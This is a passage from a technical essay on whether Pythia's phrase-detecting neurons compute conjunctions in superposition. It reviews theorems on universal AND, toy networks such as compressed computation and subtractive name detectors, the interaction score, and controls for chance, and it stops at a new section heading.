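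The same reasoning applies to phrases. An additive neuron that responds to both "social security" and "prime factors" must also respond to "social factors" or "prime security". The number of such errors grows with the number of phrases. If an additive neuron detects 1,000 phrases that have no words in common, it must also make at least 499,500 false responses, one for each pair of phrases.

These errors may do a language model little harm, since "prime security" hardly ever occurs in text. Several neurons together can also correct them. Each neuron in the six-neuron network makes mistakes on crossed pairs, but the neurons make different mistakes, so the total stays below 2.5. No threshold on a weighted sum of the 16 inputs could separate the eight athletes from the crossed pairs, because the same equation would apply to that sum. The network therefore needs its nonlinearity for this task,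 though it would not need it to detect a single name.

The argument holds only when the input is additive. If an earlier layer has given "Michael Jordan" its own representation, a neuron can respond to that representation without responding to "Michael Duncan". Google DeepMind proposed this as a reason a model might scramble names into unrelated-looking vectors before looking up facts about them.

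### Computing the AND of every pair

The six-neuron network uses a code designed for eight particular names. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* shows that randomly chosen connections can compute the AND of every pair of inputs at once, a task the paper calls universal AND. The input consists of m yes-or-no features, at most s of which are on at the same time. The layer has to provide an ε-linear representation of all m(m − 1)/2 pairwise ANDs.

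In the construction, each neuron has a weight of 1 on a random subset of the inputs and a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of two inputs, one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both inputs are on, all of these neurons are active and the average is at least 1. If only one is on, each of these neurons activates only when its subset also contains another input that is on.

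With 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons, and a 5% chance that any given neuron connects to any given input, two inputs share about 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 25 neurons. If one of the two is on together with an unrelated third input, the average over those 25 neurons is typically about 0.05, close to the correct value of 0, because only about 5% of them also connect to the third input. The naive scheme, with a separate neuron for each pair, would need about 50 times as many neurons.

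There are about 500 million ways to choose a pair and an unrelated input, so there will almost certainly be rare cases where the unrelated input happens to connect to at least half of the pair's neurons, making the reading 1/2 or more. An ε-linear representation must have a small error for every allowed input, so the theorems use enough neurons per pair to make such coincidences very unlikely. This adds powers of log m to the required width.

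The table lists three of the paper's results. The widths leave out constant factors, and the last two also leave out powers of log m.

| Result | Inputs | What the network computes | Width that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | One dimension per feature | All pairwise ANDs, in one layer | log⁸ m / ε² |
| Theorem 2 | Features in superposition | All pairwise ANDs, in one layer | √m / ε² |
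| Theorem 8 | Features in superposition | Many successive steps of up to m logic gates each | m^(2/3) · s² |

Theorem 2 needs a wider layer than Theorem 1 because its inputs overlap. Each neuron has to read its inputs from a shared vector, and the reading errors add up inside the neuron. Theorem 2's setting is closer to Pythia's, where the token embeddings already overlap.

Theorem 8 covers computations with many steps. Errors would build up across steps, so the construction puts an error-correcting layer after each one. A correcting layer of width d can handle about d^1.5 features, so m features need a width of about m^(2/3). The theorem allows the network to fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

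The paper's abstract gives a width of m^(2/3) for the universal AND task with inputs in superposition, but Theorem 2 gives √m for the same task. With m = 50,000, √m is about 224 and m^(2/3) is about 1,357, ignoring powers of log m. The larger figure is safer to quote and is still far below the number of ANDs.

The same construction works for longer phrases. With a bias of −2, a neuron activates only when at least three of its inputs are on, so it can detect trigrams.

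### What the theorems imply for a real layer

The theorems describe what happens as m becomes very large, so we can conclude little from them about a layer of ordinary size. For m = 50,000, roughly the size of Pythia's vocabulary, log⁸ m is about 1.9 × 10⁸ (using the natural logarithm). A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, and Theorem 1 would require about 23,000 times as many, even with ε = 1 and a constant factor of 1. One neuron per pair would take 1.25 billion neurons, so the construction saves neurons, but only in layers much larger than Pythia's.

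The recipe cannot be followed literally at that size, because it connects each neuron to each input with probability log² m / √d. For m = 50,000 and d = 8,192, that formula gives 117 / 90.5, or about 1.3, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

Even so, 8,192 neurons may be enough. Theorem 1 gives a sufficient width, not a necessary one, and it covers all 1.25 billion pairs. A language model needs to detect only the pairs that form useful phrases, and mistakes on pairs that almost never occur do little harm. The six-neuron network also shows that a well-chosen code can need far fewer neurons than random connections do. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, so they do not show that Pythia has learned such a code.

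Lower bounds instead show how many neurons are necessary. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds for this kind of task in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider a single architecture that must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, given the right parameters for that list.

Adler and Shavit's argument is easiest to follow when the network must always be right. Each list of ANDs then needs its own setting of the parameters. The same m′ ANDs can appear in m′! different orders, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log m′. A network of n neurons with a fixed number of square layers has about n² parameters. If each holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least about m′ log m′, so n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). They show that the bound still holds if the network may be wrong on some inputs.

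For 50,000 phrases, this gives a minimum of about 740 neurons, again ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes any such list exactly with about √m′ · log m′ neurons, or about 2,400 for 50,000 phrases, provided that only a few inputs are on at once. A layer of n neurons can compute at most about n² / log n features, which is roughly 7 million for a layer of 8,192. The theory therefore allows a Pythia layer to compute many more phrases than it has neurons.

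A layer can store many more features than it can compute. Storing m′ features takes only about log m′ dimensions, so the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number it can compute grows slightly more slowly than n². We therefore can't use an estimate of how many features a layer could store to judge how many it could compute.

Universal AND doesn't violate the lower bound, even though it produces about m²/2 outputs with a width of only √m, ignoring ε and powers of log m. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results concern different tasks. Universal AND is one fixed function, so its parameters don't have to encode which ANDs to compute. The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of ANDs it is given.

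Pythia seems closer to the second case, since it has to learn from data that "social security" is a phrase and "social factors" is not. However, a layer could compute ANDs indiscriminately, and the weights applied to its output could select among them.

### Why phrases are an easy case

When features share neurons, the activations from one feature can resemble those from another, which Gurnee and colleagues call alternating interference, or the activations from two features present together can add up to a misleading total, which they call simultaneous interference. They consider simultaneous interference much harder to handle with GELU neurons. Phrase detection largely avoids it, because two different bigrams cannot end at the same token.

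In the six-neuron network, having only one athlete's name in the input at a time keeps absent athletes from averaging as high as the one present. Suppose the input contained both "Michael Jordan" and "Lionel Messi". Neuron 2 serves both athletes, so it would receive all four first and last names and output 3. Neurons 1, 3, 4 and 6 would each output 1. The average would then be 5/3 for Michael Jordan and Lionel Messi, but also for Tim Duncan and Serena Williams, who are absent.

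Gurnee and colleagues give two more reasons to expect shared neurons in phrase detection. First, a phrase is either present or absent. Features with a continuous range of values are harder to share neurons between, because a small value of one feature can look like interference from another. Second, phrases have sharp boundaries. A neuron needs only two pieces of evidence to detect "social security", one for each token, whereas a model may have to combine many small clues to decide whether a text is in French, and there may be no clear gap between its weakest positive cases and its strongest negative ones.

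However, only different phrases of the same length are guaranteed not to end at the same token. "Social security" and "the social security" can end at the same token, and both can occur in a text about pensions, so a neuron may still receive signals from several related features at once.

Because phrases are an easy case, a positive result for them would be weak evidence about features that often occur together. The easy case also allows simpler solutions, including one with just two neurons that recognises a list of names without sharing any name detectors.

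### Four conditions for the Pythia neurons

Together, the definitions and the objections to them suggest four conditions for saying that Pythia's phrase neurons compute in superposition.

1. The neurons compute a conjunction. They must respond to the two tokens together by more than the separate responses add up to. Otherwise they only pass on information about the individual tokens.
2. Phrases share neurons. Each neuron must help to detect several unrelated phrases. Otherwise the layer is just a collection of ordinary AND gates.
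3. Phrases outnumber neurons. The layer must compute more phrases than it has neurons, and a reader must be able to tell them apart. For Gurnee and colleagues, conclusive proof of superposition requires identifying more features than there are neurons.
4. Later layers use the result. If a probe can find a phrase but the rest of the model ignores it, the phrase has no effect on what the model predicts.

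The fourth condition is open to dispute. Under the formal definition in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, a layer represents an AND if some linear readout recovers it with a small error, whether or not any later layer contains that readout. If it is enough for such a readout to exist, the first three conditions are sufficient.

The paper gives a reason to require more than the formal definition. It proves that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes pairwise ANDs readable, and it warns that a probe may therefore find concepts the model never uses. By the definition alone, an untrained layer could count as computing a huge number of phrases. What a layer computes is arguably a separate question from whether the result is useful, but the usual reason for expecting superposition in a language model is that it helps the model predict text. Training can reward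 a phrase detector for that only if the detector affects the model's predictions.

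## Small trained networks that only seem to compute in superposition

Researchers can inspect every weight in a very small network and check how it does its task. Several groups have trained such networks to compute more functions than they have neurons. Three of these networks seemed to compute in superposition, but closer study found that something else explained at least part of their success.

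### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 functions. Its input is 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them 0. For each input xᵢ, the correct output is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Each input has its own fixed random direction in the network's 1,000-dimensional residual stream, which carries the inputs straight to the output, so the neurons only have to compute the ReLU(xᵢ) terms.

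The naive solution is to compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the other 50, outputting 0 for them. When an ignored input is active, it is negative half the time, and 0 is then the correct output. Otherwise it lies between 0 and 1, and the average squared error is 1/3. The average squared error is therefore 1/6 for an ignored function and 1/12, or about 0.083, over all 100 functions.

The trained network reached about 0.06. It also handled all 100 inputs about equally well, so it seemed to compute all the functions on shared neurons. But Braun and colleagues suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called what it did "compressed computation".

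Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the residual stream. (One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had also worked on the original model.) Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost at right angles, but they typically overlap by about 0.03. Suppose x₁ is 0, x₂ is 1 and their directions overlap by 0.03. The stream then delivers 0.03 to the first output, where the correct value is 0, and the neurons can reduce the error by adding −0.03. In general, the stream delivers x − Mx, where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. To produce x + ReLU(x), the neurons must therefore supply

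ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term mixes the inputs together and was not meant to be part of the task. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network directly on this target, so they could choose M. With the original overlaps, they reproduced the original results. When they set M to 0, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs.

They also considered whether the mixing merely helped training find a good solution. To test this, they trained a network with the mixing and then continued training without it. The error immediately rose back to the naive level. With random matrices, the gain grew as the typical size of the entries increased to about 0.03, then shrank at larger sizes.

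The weights suggest why an extra term would make the task easier. When neurons serve several inputs, each input leaks into the outputs for the others. This leakage is normally an error, but here some of it is part of the target. Bhagat and colleagues found that the leakage in the trained network closely followed the entries of M. However, a network they built by hand from M performed worse than the trained one, so they had not fully explained the mechanism. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

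Pythia's token embeddings overlap too, so an early layer might use some of its neurons to correct the overlaps. The layer's contribution to the model's accuracy would then be poor evidence of how many phrases it computes. The case that the phrase neurons compute in superposition depends instead on which phrases activate which neurons.

### The same task with a different penalty

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection from the experiment, so that the target was just the 100 ReLUs. When they trained the network on squared error, it computed only half of the functions. Training it on the fourth power of the error instead produced a much better candidate for computation in superposition than the original experiment did.

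Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much loss as four errors of ½. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as sixteen. The fourth power therefore penalizes ignoring a function more heavily, relative to making small errors on all of them. The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and the naive solution's loss was about 28 times as high. Networks trained with each of the other tested exponents above 2 also spread the error evenly.

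In this network, each input strongly activates between five and seven neurons, and each neuron serves between ten and twelve inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked that the set of active neurons identifies the input by moving the activations that one input produced onto another input's neurons. In every pair they tested, the largest output was then the one for the second input. Sharing neurons reduces the outputs to about 81% of their correct size, but smaller outputs leak less into the other functions.

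This arrangement resembles the phrase neurons, where a few neurons stand out for each phrase and each neuron responds to many phrases. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) reports a similar code in a small network trained to identify which few tokens from a large vocabulary are in its input. So training can produce such codes. But neither task involves detecting pairs, and Gibson says there is no evidence that large language models use the mechanism in his network. The choice of loss clearly matters too, and language models train on a different loss, based on the probability they give to the correct next token.

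### A circuit that uses every neuron for every pair

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) studied a task closer to phrase detection. He trained a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons on universal AND. The network had 100 yes-or-no inputs, exactly three of which were on at a time. A linear readout, trained together with the neurons, had to recover all 4,950 pairwise ANDs.

The network solved the task approximately. Every neuron connects to every input and contributes to every output, whereas *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* proposes sparse connections. A neuron's weights take two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern in which inputs get which value.

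For any two inputs, these weights divide the neurons into four groups. Neurons in group A have a weight of 0.1 on both inputs, and those in group C have −0.25 on both. Neurons in group B₁ have 0.1 on the first input and −0.25 on the second, and those in group B₂ have the reverse. The table gives the output of a neuron in each group, with a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off.

| First input | Second input | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
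|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. The third active input adds noise to every neuron, but averaging over hundreds of neurons in the readout removes much of it. Newgas argues, using some approximations, that this makes the dense circuit more accurate than the sparse one when few inputs are on. Training also included a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading the computation over many neurons.

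In the table, the neurons in group A only add their inputs, with each active input raising their output by 0.1. They look like AND gates because they respond most strongly when both inputs are on. The AND depends on the other groups, whose negative weights push the pre-activation below 0, where the ReLU outputs 0. So a neuron's strong response to a pair is not enough to show that it computes a conjunction.

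By a simple count, this network computes in superposition, because 4,950 ANDs can be read from its 1,000 neurons with some error. However, the input weights hardly needed training. When Newgas froze them at random values and trained only the readout, he saw a similar pattern of readout weights. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a post about the same experiments, he reports that the loss was worse only by a constant factor. As an alternative reading of his results, he suggests that random mixtures of sparse inputs already allow a linear readout to recover any logical function of them, with some error.

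Newgas also found that the network shared its neurons even when it had a neuron for every pair and could have computed each AND separately. So we can't conclude from shared neurons alone that a Pythia layer has more phrases to detect than neurons.

When ten or more inputs were on at once, the network also began to drop the circuit, especially if it had no more neurons than inputs. Sometimes it just output about 0.4 for each active member of a pair, so a threshold of 0.6 would still classify every case correctly even though the network had computed no AND.

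In Pythia 1B, between one and five neurons usually stood out for a given phrase. We wouldn't expect that if the model used the dense circuit, because every neuron would contribute to every phrase. A large model could still contain a dense circuit alongside its phrase neurons, and a probe limited to a few neurons would be badly suited to finding it. Newgas wrote that there was indirect evidence of such circuitry in real language models, "but no solid example".

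### Names that cancel out

The third network learned to recognise the eight athletes from the hand-built example with six neurons. It only partly used the hand-built network's additive method. A couple of its neurons responded to real names and counted in favour of them. Others formed pairs that responded to crossed names, such as "Michael Duncan", and counted against them.

This subtractive method can do the whole task with two neurons. Each first name gets its own score, and the matching last name gets the negative of that score. For example, "Michael" could score 1 and "Jordan" −1, "Tim" 2 and "Duncan" −2, and "Babe" 3 and "Ruth" −3. One neuron computes the ReLU of the sum of the two scores, and the other computes the ReLU of minus that sum.

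| Input | Sum of scores | ReLU(sum) | ReLU(−sum) | Real name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Tim Duncan | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Michael Duncan | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Tim Jordan | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Babe Jordan | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 0 | no |

The inputs for a real name cancel to 0, so neither neuron activates. A crossed name leaves a remainder, which activates one of the two. If the output is 0.5 minus both activations, it is positive only for real names.

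The layer computes only one new feature, whether the two names belong together, and needs just two neurons to do this for any number of athletes. That looks like an extreme case of computation in superposition, but to count as one, the two neurons would have to provide at least three recoverable features. "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" both produce 0 and 0, so the outputs don't show which athlete the input named.

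A small relative error in the weights could also make the result wrong. With 50,000 names and whole-number scores, the scores run up to 50,000, but the neurons would have to distinguish a sum of 0 from a sum of 1. The method also works badly for phrases that share words. For "public health" and "mental health" to both cancel, "public" and "mental" need the same score. Adding "mental illness" to the list would then make "public illness" cancel as well.

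A clever encoding can preserve the identity of the input. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Ball and the Box* that if k inputs are on at once, a vector of 2k numbers can be enough to read off every pairwise AND, however many inputs there are. But each AND needs its own threshold unit to read it, and the encoding uses large coefficients and leaves small margins for error. They conclude that several mechanisms are consistent with a width far below the number of features, so counting dimensions alone cannot identify computation in superposition.

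A high probe score would not rule out the subtractive method in Pythia, because a probe can give a negative weight to a neuron that is silent on a phrase and active on its near misses. The activations are better evidence, and they fit additive voting better. The neurons Gurnee and colleagues examined fire on their phrases, whereas subtractive neurons would be silent on them. The three "social security" neurons together also single out that phrase, which a bare yes or no could not do.

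But the trained athlete network used both methods at once, and a large model might too. A search for neurons that fire on phrases could easily miss subtractive neurons. These neurons could also be useful to the model, since the residual stream still carries the two separate tokens and a later layer could combine them with the signal that they belong together.

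## Whether the neurons compute a conjunction

A neuron that responds most strongly to "social security" may only be adding evidence for "social" to evidence for "security". In the dense circuit that Newgas trained, the neurons that responded most strongly to a pair did only this. If Pythia's phrase neurons compute a conjunction, the effect of the two tokens together must differ from the sum of their separate effects.

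### The interaction score

The interaction score measures this extra effect. Google DeepMind, which calls it the non-linear excess, defines it from a neuron's average response in four cases:

interaction score = both tokens − first only − second only + neither.

The table works it out for a signal s that only adds, and for the same signal after a threshold.

| Tokens present | Example | Additive signal s | ReLU(s − 1) |
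|---|---|---|---|
| Both | "social security" | 2 | 1 |
| First only | "social media" | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | "airport security" | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | "living room" | 0 | 0 |
| **Interaction score** | | **0** | **1** |

An additive signal scores 0, however large the two contributions are. An AND gate scores 1. An OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one token is present, scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

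The score includes the "neither" case because many neurons have an average activation far from 0. Adding 5 to every value of s gives 7, 6, 6 and 5, and the score is still 0. Without the "neither" term, the score would be −5, and the neuron would look like an OR gate.

In Newgas's dense circuit, neurons with positive weights on both inputs score 0, and those with one positive and one negative weight score −0.1. Most of the AND comes from the second group, because the readout subtracts their outputs.

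A small positive score is weak evidence of a conjunction in a GELU neuron, because GELU curves near 0. Suppose each token adds 0.5 to the pre-activation and the bias is 0. The outputs are 0.84, 0.35, 0.35 and 0, so the score is about 0.15, whereas a ReLU neuron would score 0. Google DeepMind raises the possibility that a neuron could score above 0 without ever having a positive output. This happens with pre-activations of 0, −1, −1 and −2, which give outputs of 0, −0.16, −0.16 and −0.05 and a score of 0.27. The score is therefore more informative when compared with the neuron's response to the phrase. The two are equal for the AND gate in the table, but the score is only 18% of the response in the first example.

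### Why a perfect probe is not enough

A threshold of 1.5 on the additive signal picks out the phrase perfectly, as it does with the inputs to the AND gate. A probe that distinguishes the phrase from near misses therefore does not by itself show that a neuron has computed an AND. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with probes in general. If a model represents "red" and "triangle" as two directions, a probe on their sum can seem to have found a feature for red triangles.

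An interaction score would distinguish an AND from a sum, but it can't be computed directly from the compound-word dataset, because every sequence there ends with at least one of the phrase's two words in place. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on the phrase and 1 on each kind of near miss. If it averages 0 on text with neither word, it is additive. If it averages 1 there, it has a baseline of 1 and responds further only to the whole phrase, so its score is 1.

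The missing case matters less if activations are measured after the GELU, because the GELU's output never falls below about −0.17. If a neuron's average for the phrase exceeds the sum of its two near-miss averages by more than 0.17, its interaction score must be positive, whatever the missing average is. The existing dataset could therefore be used to identify the clearest conjunctions, but Gurnee and colleagues don't report interaction scores.

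Their plot of three "social security" neurons includes something close to the missing case. Besides responses to the phrase and its near misses, it has a histogram of the neurons' responses to a wider range of text, nearly all of which presumably contains neither word. The average of those responses could serve as the fourth term. Gurnee and colleagues instead used the histogram to show that some other inputs activate each neuron more than the phrase does.

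Even with all four averages, the surrounding text can make an additive neuron appear to compute a conjunction. If "retirement" often comes earlier in passages that end in "social security", and adds 1 to the neuron's input, the neuron's four values may become 3, 1, 1 and 0. The score is then 1, although the neuron only adds the contributions of three words. Changing only the last two tokens of a fixed passage avoids this problem.

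### Values before and after the GELU

It also matters whether a plot shows values before or after the GELU. Gurnee and colleagues trained their probes on the values after it, because the model uses weighted sums of those values. But for histograms of individual neurons, they often plotted pre-activations, which show the negative range more clearly and avoid a large spike near 0. In describing the "social security" total, they don't specify which values they added.

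If the total is a sum of the neurons' pre-activations, it could single out the phrase without any neuron computing a conjunction. Suppose that "social" and "security" each add 1 to the pre-activations of all three neurons, while "prime" and "factors" each add 2 to that of neuron 1 only.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
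| "social media" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "airport security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "prime factors" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| "prime security" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Neuron 1 responds more to "prime factors" than to "social security", but a threshold of 5.5 on the total picks out "social security" alone. The neurons in this example only add, yet they show the pattern that Gurnee and colleagues describe.

Pre-activations can still be good evidence, depending on where they lie relative to 0. If the near misses lie well below 0 and the phrase lies well above it, the GELU will remove most of the response to the near misses and keep the response to the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues write that the three neurons mostly don't activate for bigrams with just one of the words, which, taken literally, describes an AND. But their evidence is that the phrase's histograms lie well to the right of those for the near misses,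 and this would also be true of an additive neuron with values of 2 for the phrase and 1 for the near misses.

### An argument from Pythia's architecture

The best argument against the additive explanation is that the neurons in layer 1 have to do the combining themselves, because no earlier part of the model could have done much of it. This is inferred from Pythia's architecture, not measured.

Because attention and MLP run in parallel, the MLP of layer 1 reads only the token's embedding and the outputs of layer 0. Of these, only the attention output can carry information about "social". At "security" the MLP therefore receives roughly

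(a vector for "security") + (a vector copied from "social").

A neuron's weights convert each of the two vectors into a number and add the numbers, so the pre-activation is roughly additive, with an interaction score near 0. If the neuron's output has a large positive score, its GELU must have produced most of it. This argument applies to N111 because N111 is in layer 1 of its model.

The argument shows where the AND is computed, if there is one, but not that the outputs have large scores. The additive picture is also only approximate, because attention and normalisation can each introduce some interaction before the neuron.

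Attention weights can depend on both tokens. A head that always attends to the preceding token copies "social" with the same strength whatever follows it, but another head might give "social" a weight of 0.9 when the current token is "security" and 0.5 when it is "media". If a full copy of "social" would add 1 to the pre-activation, and "security" also adds 1, the pre-activation is 1.9 for "social security", 0.5 for "social media", 1 for "security" without "social", and 0 for "media" without "social". The score is then 1.9 − 0.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.4 before the GELU, so the attention head has already contributed to recognising the pair.

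Layer normalisation rescales the whole vector before it enters the MLP, by a factor that depends on all its entries. If the vector for "social security" is 20% shorter than the others, additive values of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become 2.5, 1, 1 and 0, and the score rises to 0.5. Rescaling seems a poor way to detect particular phrases, because the same factor applies to every neuron in the layer. It can strengthen a neuron's response to the phrase, but it can't turn a negative weighted sum into a positive one.

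Comparing a neuron's interaction score before and after the GELU would show both effects. Google DeepMind made that comparison for neurons that help a model recall which sport an athlete plays, but not for these phrase-detecting neurons.

The comparison matters even more in layers 2 and 3. By then the MLP of layer 1 has added its output to the residual stream, and that output may include a direction for "social security". If a later neuron responds to this one direction, its output will have a large interaction score even though an earlier layer computed the AND. Gurnee and colleagues plotted compound-word neurons from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, so the argument from architecture applies to only some of them.

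In Google DeepMind's study of athletes' names, the team replaced the input to the layer 2 MLP of Pythia 2.8B with the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The MLPs of layers 2 to 6 could still identify the athlete's sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. So even at layer 2, the sum keeps most of the information needed for this task.

The MLPs then make this additive input much less additive. If a layer were additive, its outputs for two real names would add up to the same total as its outputs for the two crossed names. On a scale where 0% means the totals are equal and 100% means the equality fails completely, Google DeepMind measured 60% to 70% for most of the five MLPs and slightly less for layer 2. The residual stream, which also keeps the original inputs, rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

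The evidence for layer 1 is less direct. Google DeepMind combined every first name in its dataset with every surname and separated the known people from the unknown ones. Even the layer 1 MLP produced larger outputs for known names, which suggests that it responds to particular pairs. However, an additive layer could also do this, because the length of a sum of two vectors depends on the angle between them. Some pairs would therefore produce larger outputs without any nonlinear combination.

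### ANDs from random weights

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* proves that, when few inputs are active, a wide ReLU layer with random weights and no biases can also compute ANDs that it never learned.

Four neurons are enough to show the mechanism. Each has a weight of 1 or −1 on each of two inputs, and the column headings give the signs of the two weights.

| First input | Second input | + + | + − | − + | − − | AND readout | XOR readout |
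|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The AND readout adds the outputs of the two neurons whose weights have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the two whose weights have opposite signs, and halves the result. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its readout adds the outputs of the two neurons whose weights have opposite signs.

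In a wide layer with random weights, about a quarter of the neurons fall into each group for any given pair. When one input of the pair is on, neurons with matching signs and neurons with opposite signs have the same average output, so these averages cancel. When both are on, neurons with matching signs have a higher average output after the ReLU, because matching weights reinforce each other while opposite weights partly cancel. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons. Another theorem in the paper covers inputs that already overlap, if they all have about the same length, which layer normalisation roughly ensures in Pythia.

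This readout uses every neuron in the layer, so it can't explain why a probe in Pythia needs only one neuron. But Gurnee and colleagues searched thousands of neurons for the best ones, and a search that large can find good ones by chance.

As an idealisation, suppose that each token adds a random amount to a neuron's pre-activation, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The amount differs between neurons and depends on whether the token comes first or second. In a layer of 8,192 neurons, as in Pythia 1B, about four neurons will receive at least 2 from "social" and at least 2 from "security".

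If a neuron receives exactly 2 from each of the phrase's two tokens, its pre-activation is 4 for the phrase. For a near miss it is 2 plus a random amount, which exceeds 4 only about 2.3% of the time. On 2,000 real occurrences and 8,000 near misses, a probe on this neuron would have an F1 of about 0.96. The neuron would also respond at least as strongly to one in 430 random token pairs as to the phrase, so it would seem to detect many unrelated bigrams. If the pre-activations of three such neurons are added, the total is 12 for the phrase, and only about one random pair in two million reaches that.

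So random, additive neurons could in principle produce the high probe scores, the unrelated triggers and the well-separated total. The calculation's assumptions favor this explanation, since it ignores noise from the rest of the passage and assumes that an attention head delivers a clean signal from the preceding token, which the model would have to learn. Still, these three findings are weaker evidence of learned conjunctions than they first appear.

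The closest thing to a test of this in the Pythia study is its comparison of real neurons with random mixtures of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix, searched the resulting dimensions for good phrase detectors, and averaged the results over five matrices. The real neurons did better, which counts against pure chance because the search had just as many random mixtures to choose from. But each mixture adds up the nonlinear outputs of thousands of neurons, which may make it noisier than a single neuron with random weights. The comparison also can't show whether the real neurons do better because they compute ANDs or for some other reason.

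### XORs that a model seems not to need

Marks (2024) found in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that a trained language model also makes seemingly useless combinations of features readable. Marks had doubted this and ran the experiments to refute it.

XORs are a stricter test than ANDs because thresholding a weighted sum of the inputs can't produce them. If each input alone pushes the sum above the threshold, both together push it further above, but an XOR requires the sum to fall back below. So if a probe detects an XOR, an earlier step must have combined the inputs nonlinearly.

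Marks took statements about where cities are, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the other half. Marks then used linear probes on layer 14 of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether a statement began with "Alice:" or contained a negation, but not both (the XOR of the two features). The model has no obvious reason to compute this. Yet in every case Marks tried, including other pairs of features, probes detected the XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

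*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* suggests that its theorem about random weights could explain these XORs. Marks had already tested a similar explanation by shuffling the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices, and concluded that chance was not responsible. But a commenter on the post objected that a randomised model wouldn't be expected to have good general representations. Shuffling every layer may stop attention from carrying clean signals about "Alice" and the negation to the last token, which would leave the later MLPs with little to combine. The theorem assumes that those signals are present.

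Other explanations involve the features the model does use. One commenter suggested that two features interfere when they share attention heads or neurons, so the model represents each slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe could detect the difference. Marks gave the most weight to a related explanation, that a probe can combine many weak signals from useful features that happen to correlate with the AND. Newgas argued that a circuit that learns one logical operation also makes the others readable by a probe.

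It isn't clear that this happens in the early layers of Pythia. A probe that detects OR instead of XOR is still right in three of the four cases, so 75% accuracy is not evidence of an XOR. One commenter reported that probes on Pythia 70M, the model that contains N111, exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. Another tested a different model and reached at most 75%. These are informal results for other features, but they suggest that models don't always make arbitrary combinations readable.

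### Controls for chance

One could test how much chance contributes in Pythia by replacing the input weights of the layer 1 MLP with random ones and repeating the search for phrase neurons. Keeping the embeddings and attention heads unchanged would give the random neurons the same information about "social" and "security" as the trained ones. If the best random neurons detect phrases as well as the best trained ones, high probe scores are not evidence that the MLP learned to detect phrases.

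The interaction score would help interpret the result. In the idealised calculation, a GELU neuron with no bias that receives 2 from each token has a score of about 0.57 and a response of 4 to the phrase, so only about a seventh of its response comes from the interaction between the two tokens. With a bias of −2, the same neuron has a score of about 1.4 and a response of about 2, which makes it a fairly good AND gate even though its weights are random. The control should therefore keep the trained biases, and a large interaction score alone would not show that the weights had learned the phrase.

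Another control is to search for neurons that detect arbitrary pairs of tokens, such as "living factors" or "magnetic court". A random layer should detect these pairs about as well as "social security", whereas a layer that has learned phrases should detect the real ones better. The compound-word dataset contains only real phrases, and arbitrary pairs hardly ever occur in text, so researchers would have to insert them into existing passages. They could use the same passages for the real phrases and all their near misses, so that differences in the surrounding text couldn't make a neuron appear to compute a conjunction.

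## Whether the phrases outnumber the neurons

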